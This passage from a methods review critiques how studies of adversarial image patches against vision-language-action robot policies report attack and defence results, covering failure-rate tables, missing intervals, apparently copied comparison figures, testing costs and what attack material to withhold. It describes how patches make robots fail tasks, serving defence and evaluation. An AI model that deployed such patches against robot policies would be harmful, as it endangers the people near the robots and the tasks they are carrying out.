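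*RECLAIM*, which finds and masks patches, also works without retraining. Its main test used OpenVLA on 40 LIBERO tasks, with two starting states per task and three patch positions per state. That makes 80 runs without a patch and 240 with each kind of patch.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot failed its task. The studies used different policies, attacks and lengths of exposure, so the rows cannot be used to rank the defences.

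| Test | Undefended, attacked | Defended, attacked | Defended, no attack | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Zhang, simulation | 100.0% | 25.9% | 23.3% | 2.6 points |
| Yin and Zhang, real arm | 77.0% | 32.6% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Horiba and colleagues, π0.5, ten intervals | 74.0% | 67.6% | 45.4% | 22.2 points |
| Horiba and colleagues, SmolVLA, ten intervals | 93.8% | 92.4% | 63.4% | 29.0 points |
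| *RECLAIM*, UADA patch | 100.0% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 14.6 points |

The next table checks each study against the reporting items.

| Item | Yin and Zhang | Horiba and colleagues | *RECLAIM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event | None, counts failed tasks | None, counts failed tasks | None, counts failed tasks |
| Judge | Simulator; not named for the real arm | Simulator | Simulator |
| Threat model | Full access to the policy and defence | Attacker's knowledge of the guard not stated | Attacker's knowledge of the defence not stated |
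| Rebuilt attack | Yes in simulation, unclear on the real arm | No | No |
| Budget | Several patch sizes, but not which one the real trials used | Length of exposure; other settings follow the original UADA | Patch size and positions, but no optimisation steps |
| ASR@k | No | No | No |
| Clean rate and benign success | In simulation only | Yes | Yes |
| Undefended rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts | By task on the real arm, by suite in simulation | Totals only | By suite |
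| Training seeds | Three runs, but not what varied between them | One version of each policy | No retrained versions |
| Interval | Standard errors in simulation, none on the real arm | None | None |
| Stopping rule | Number of runs only | Number of runs only | Number of runs only |

None of the three studies measures harm separately. Yin and Zhang come closest, because a major spill counts as a failure in their pouring task, but they do not say how many failures were spills.

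#### What the omissions hide

On the real arm, Yin and Zhang's undefended policy failed 28.4% of trials without a patch, and the defended policy failed 32.6% with one. The 4.2-point gap could come from the patch, the retraining or chance. Running the defended policy without a patch would have helped to separate these explanations, but it would have taken 500 more trials. The defence still clearly worked, since the undefended policy failed 77.0% of trials with the patch.

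Testers should say which comparison figures they measured themselves. *VLAGuard* lists eight failure rates with no patch or a random patch for an older defence, the encoder retraining of Xu and colleagues. Seven are identical to the rates Xu and colleagues published, which fresh runs would be very unlikely to produce. Some rates under attack also seem to be in the wrong place. On the Object suite, for example, Xu and colleagues report 43.9% under UPA, but *VLAGuard* lists it under UADA. These problems make the comparison less reliable.

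*Detect and Suppress* omits confidence intervals, which matters because most of its gains are small. The largest gain against the UADA patch was 6.4 points, for π0.5 with ten intervals. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain would be about 1 to 12 points. The other three gains were between 1.0 and 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. When the patch stayed in view throughout, π0.5 succeeded in 9.0% of runs with the guard and 12.4% without it.

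The guard did much better against an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper. With ten intervals, it raised π0.5's success rate from 4.4% to 33.6%, although the researchers had trained the detector on that same picture. They also tuned the guard's strength separately for each attack condition. The condition would be unknown in deployment, but the best settings were similar enough that a single one might work.

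*RECLAIM* also tests the defence on NORA, another VLA, and reports a success rate of 40.12% without giving the number of runs. The rate can't come from 240 runs, because 96 successes would be 40.00% and 97 would be 40.42%. It would fit 69 successes in 172 runs.

Masking also has drawbacks that the average clean rate partly hides. On the Long suite, masking lowered success from 10 to 6 of 20 runs with no patch, and by 25 percentage points with a plain grey patch. Every 20 control steps, it took almost six seconds to choose a new edit, which may be too long for a real arm carrying a full cup.

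### The cost on real robots

Running all these tests on hardware may be impractical for most laboratories. Abuelsamen estimates that a thorough comparison of two policies on three tasks takes 942 real runs. For each policy and task, that includes 57 runs from matched starting states and 100 with unfamiliar objects. At one minute per run, this takes about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. An attack test needs more runs, because testers have to run the defended policy both with and without the attack.

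Many items in the reporting table take no extra robot time. Testers can state the unsafe event, threat model, budget, raw counts and stopping rule, and calculate an interval from runs they already have. They need extra runs to measure the clean rate and the undefended rate, to test more training seeds and to repeat attempts.

Automation can reduce human labour. Abuelsamen cites AutoEval, an automated test station that completed about 850 runs in 24 hours with three human interventions. Attack tests would be harder to automate, since somebody may have to reposition a knife or clean up a spill.

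Better statistical methods can reduce the number of runs needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a sequential test that compares two policies with up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential methods. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several policies at once, concentrating runs on the pairs that are hardest to separate, and needs up to 50% fewer hardware runs than existing rigorous methods. Testers can stop at any time, as long as they decide before the first run how to divide the permitted error rate among the comparisons. They can use a simulator to plan this division, and a poor simulator makes the test less efficient but doesn't invalidate the result.

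Another method, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), combines a few real runs with many simulated ones. According to Abuelsamen, this saves up to a quarter of the real runs when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. It may save few runs when testing attacks, because an attack's strength can differ greatly between a simulator and a real arm.

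#### The smallest useful report

A team with little robot time can make a narrower claim. Suppose it has one defended policy, one attack rebuilt against that policy, and time for 40 runs. It uses 20 starting states, each run once with the attack and once without. The results could fit in a few lines:

- The arm dropped an object in 3 of 20 attacked runs and 0 of 20 clean runs.
- It completed the task in 16 of the clean runs.
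- The 95% interval for the attacked rate is 3% to 38%.
- The team made one attempt per starting state and fixed the number of runs in advance.

The team also has to define a drop, name the judge and describe the attack. It can leave out the undefended rate if it doesn't claim that the defence helped, and a second training seed if it makes no claim about the training method.

Small samples also limit what testers can say about individual tasks. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses ten runs per task, so it reports results for the whole benchmark and recommends at least 100 runs for claims about a single task.

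### Releasing the results of every run

Testers can make a report much more useful by publishing a file with one row per run. Each row should give the policy version, attack, scenario, attempt number, task outcome and the judge's label, with a video where possible. Readers can then weight the tasks differently, match attacked runs with clean ones, calculate ASR@k or find the best attack for each scenario. For *RECLAIM*, such a file would also show how many NORA runs there were.

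Kress-Gazit and colleagues urge researchers to release this kind of data, and note that people often can't interpret published robot data because nobody has explained what the columns mean. A short description of each column would solve this. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of how VLAs work internally, comes with simulation data and scored videos of its real-robot runs. Wu and colleagues plan to release their code and detailed results, but say that any attack materials should be reviewed for misuse risk before release.

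#### What to withhold

Some details would help an attacker more than a reader. The image file of a finished patch, for example, gives an attacker a working tool. Readers can interpret the rate without it, using the patch's size, the number of optimisation steps, the attacker's access and the results. A clear view of the patch in a video may also be enough to copy it, so testers can blur the patch before publication.

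The AAIMES Network recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to developers who need to fix the weakness. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party and publishing its statement in the report. For a robot policy, that party could rerun an attack withheld from the report on a sample of the scenarios and check the reported rate of unsafe behaviour.

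*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics. The researchers told OpenAI and Google about a weakness in their models, offered them about 90 days before publication and kept the working attack code private. They published the finding because deployed systems already had the weakness, and staying silent would only have delayed defences.

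If a report withholds an attack, other researchers can't test new defences against it. Secrecy also achieves little when the attack is already public or obvious. For example, a report can't describe the danger of a knife lying on a cup without telling readers how to create it. A sensible rule is to withhold ready-to-use patches and code for new attacks from the public, offer them to vetted researchers, and publish all the counts.

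Testers should also keep some ordinary scenarios private, even if publishing them wouldn't help an attacker, so that developers can't train on them. Ideally, an independent body would hold this private set.
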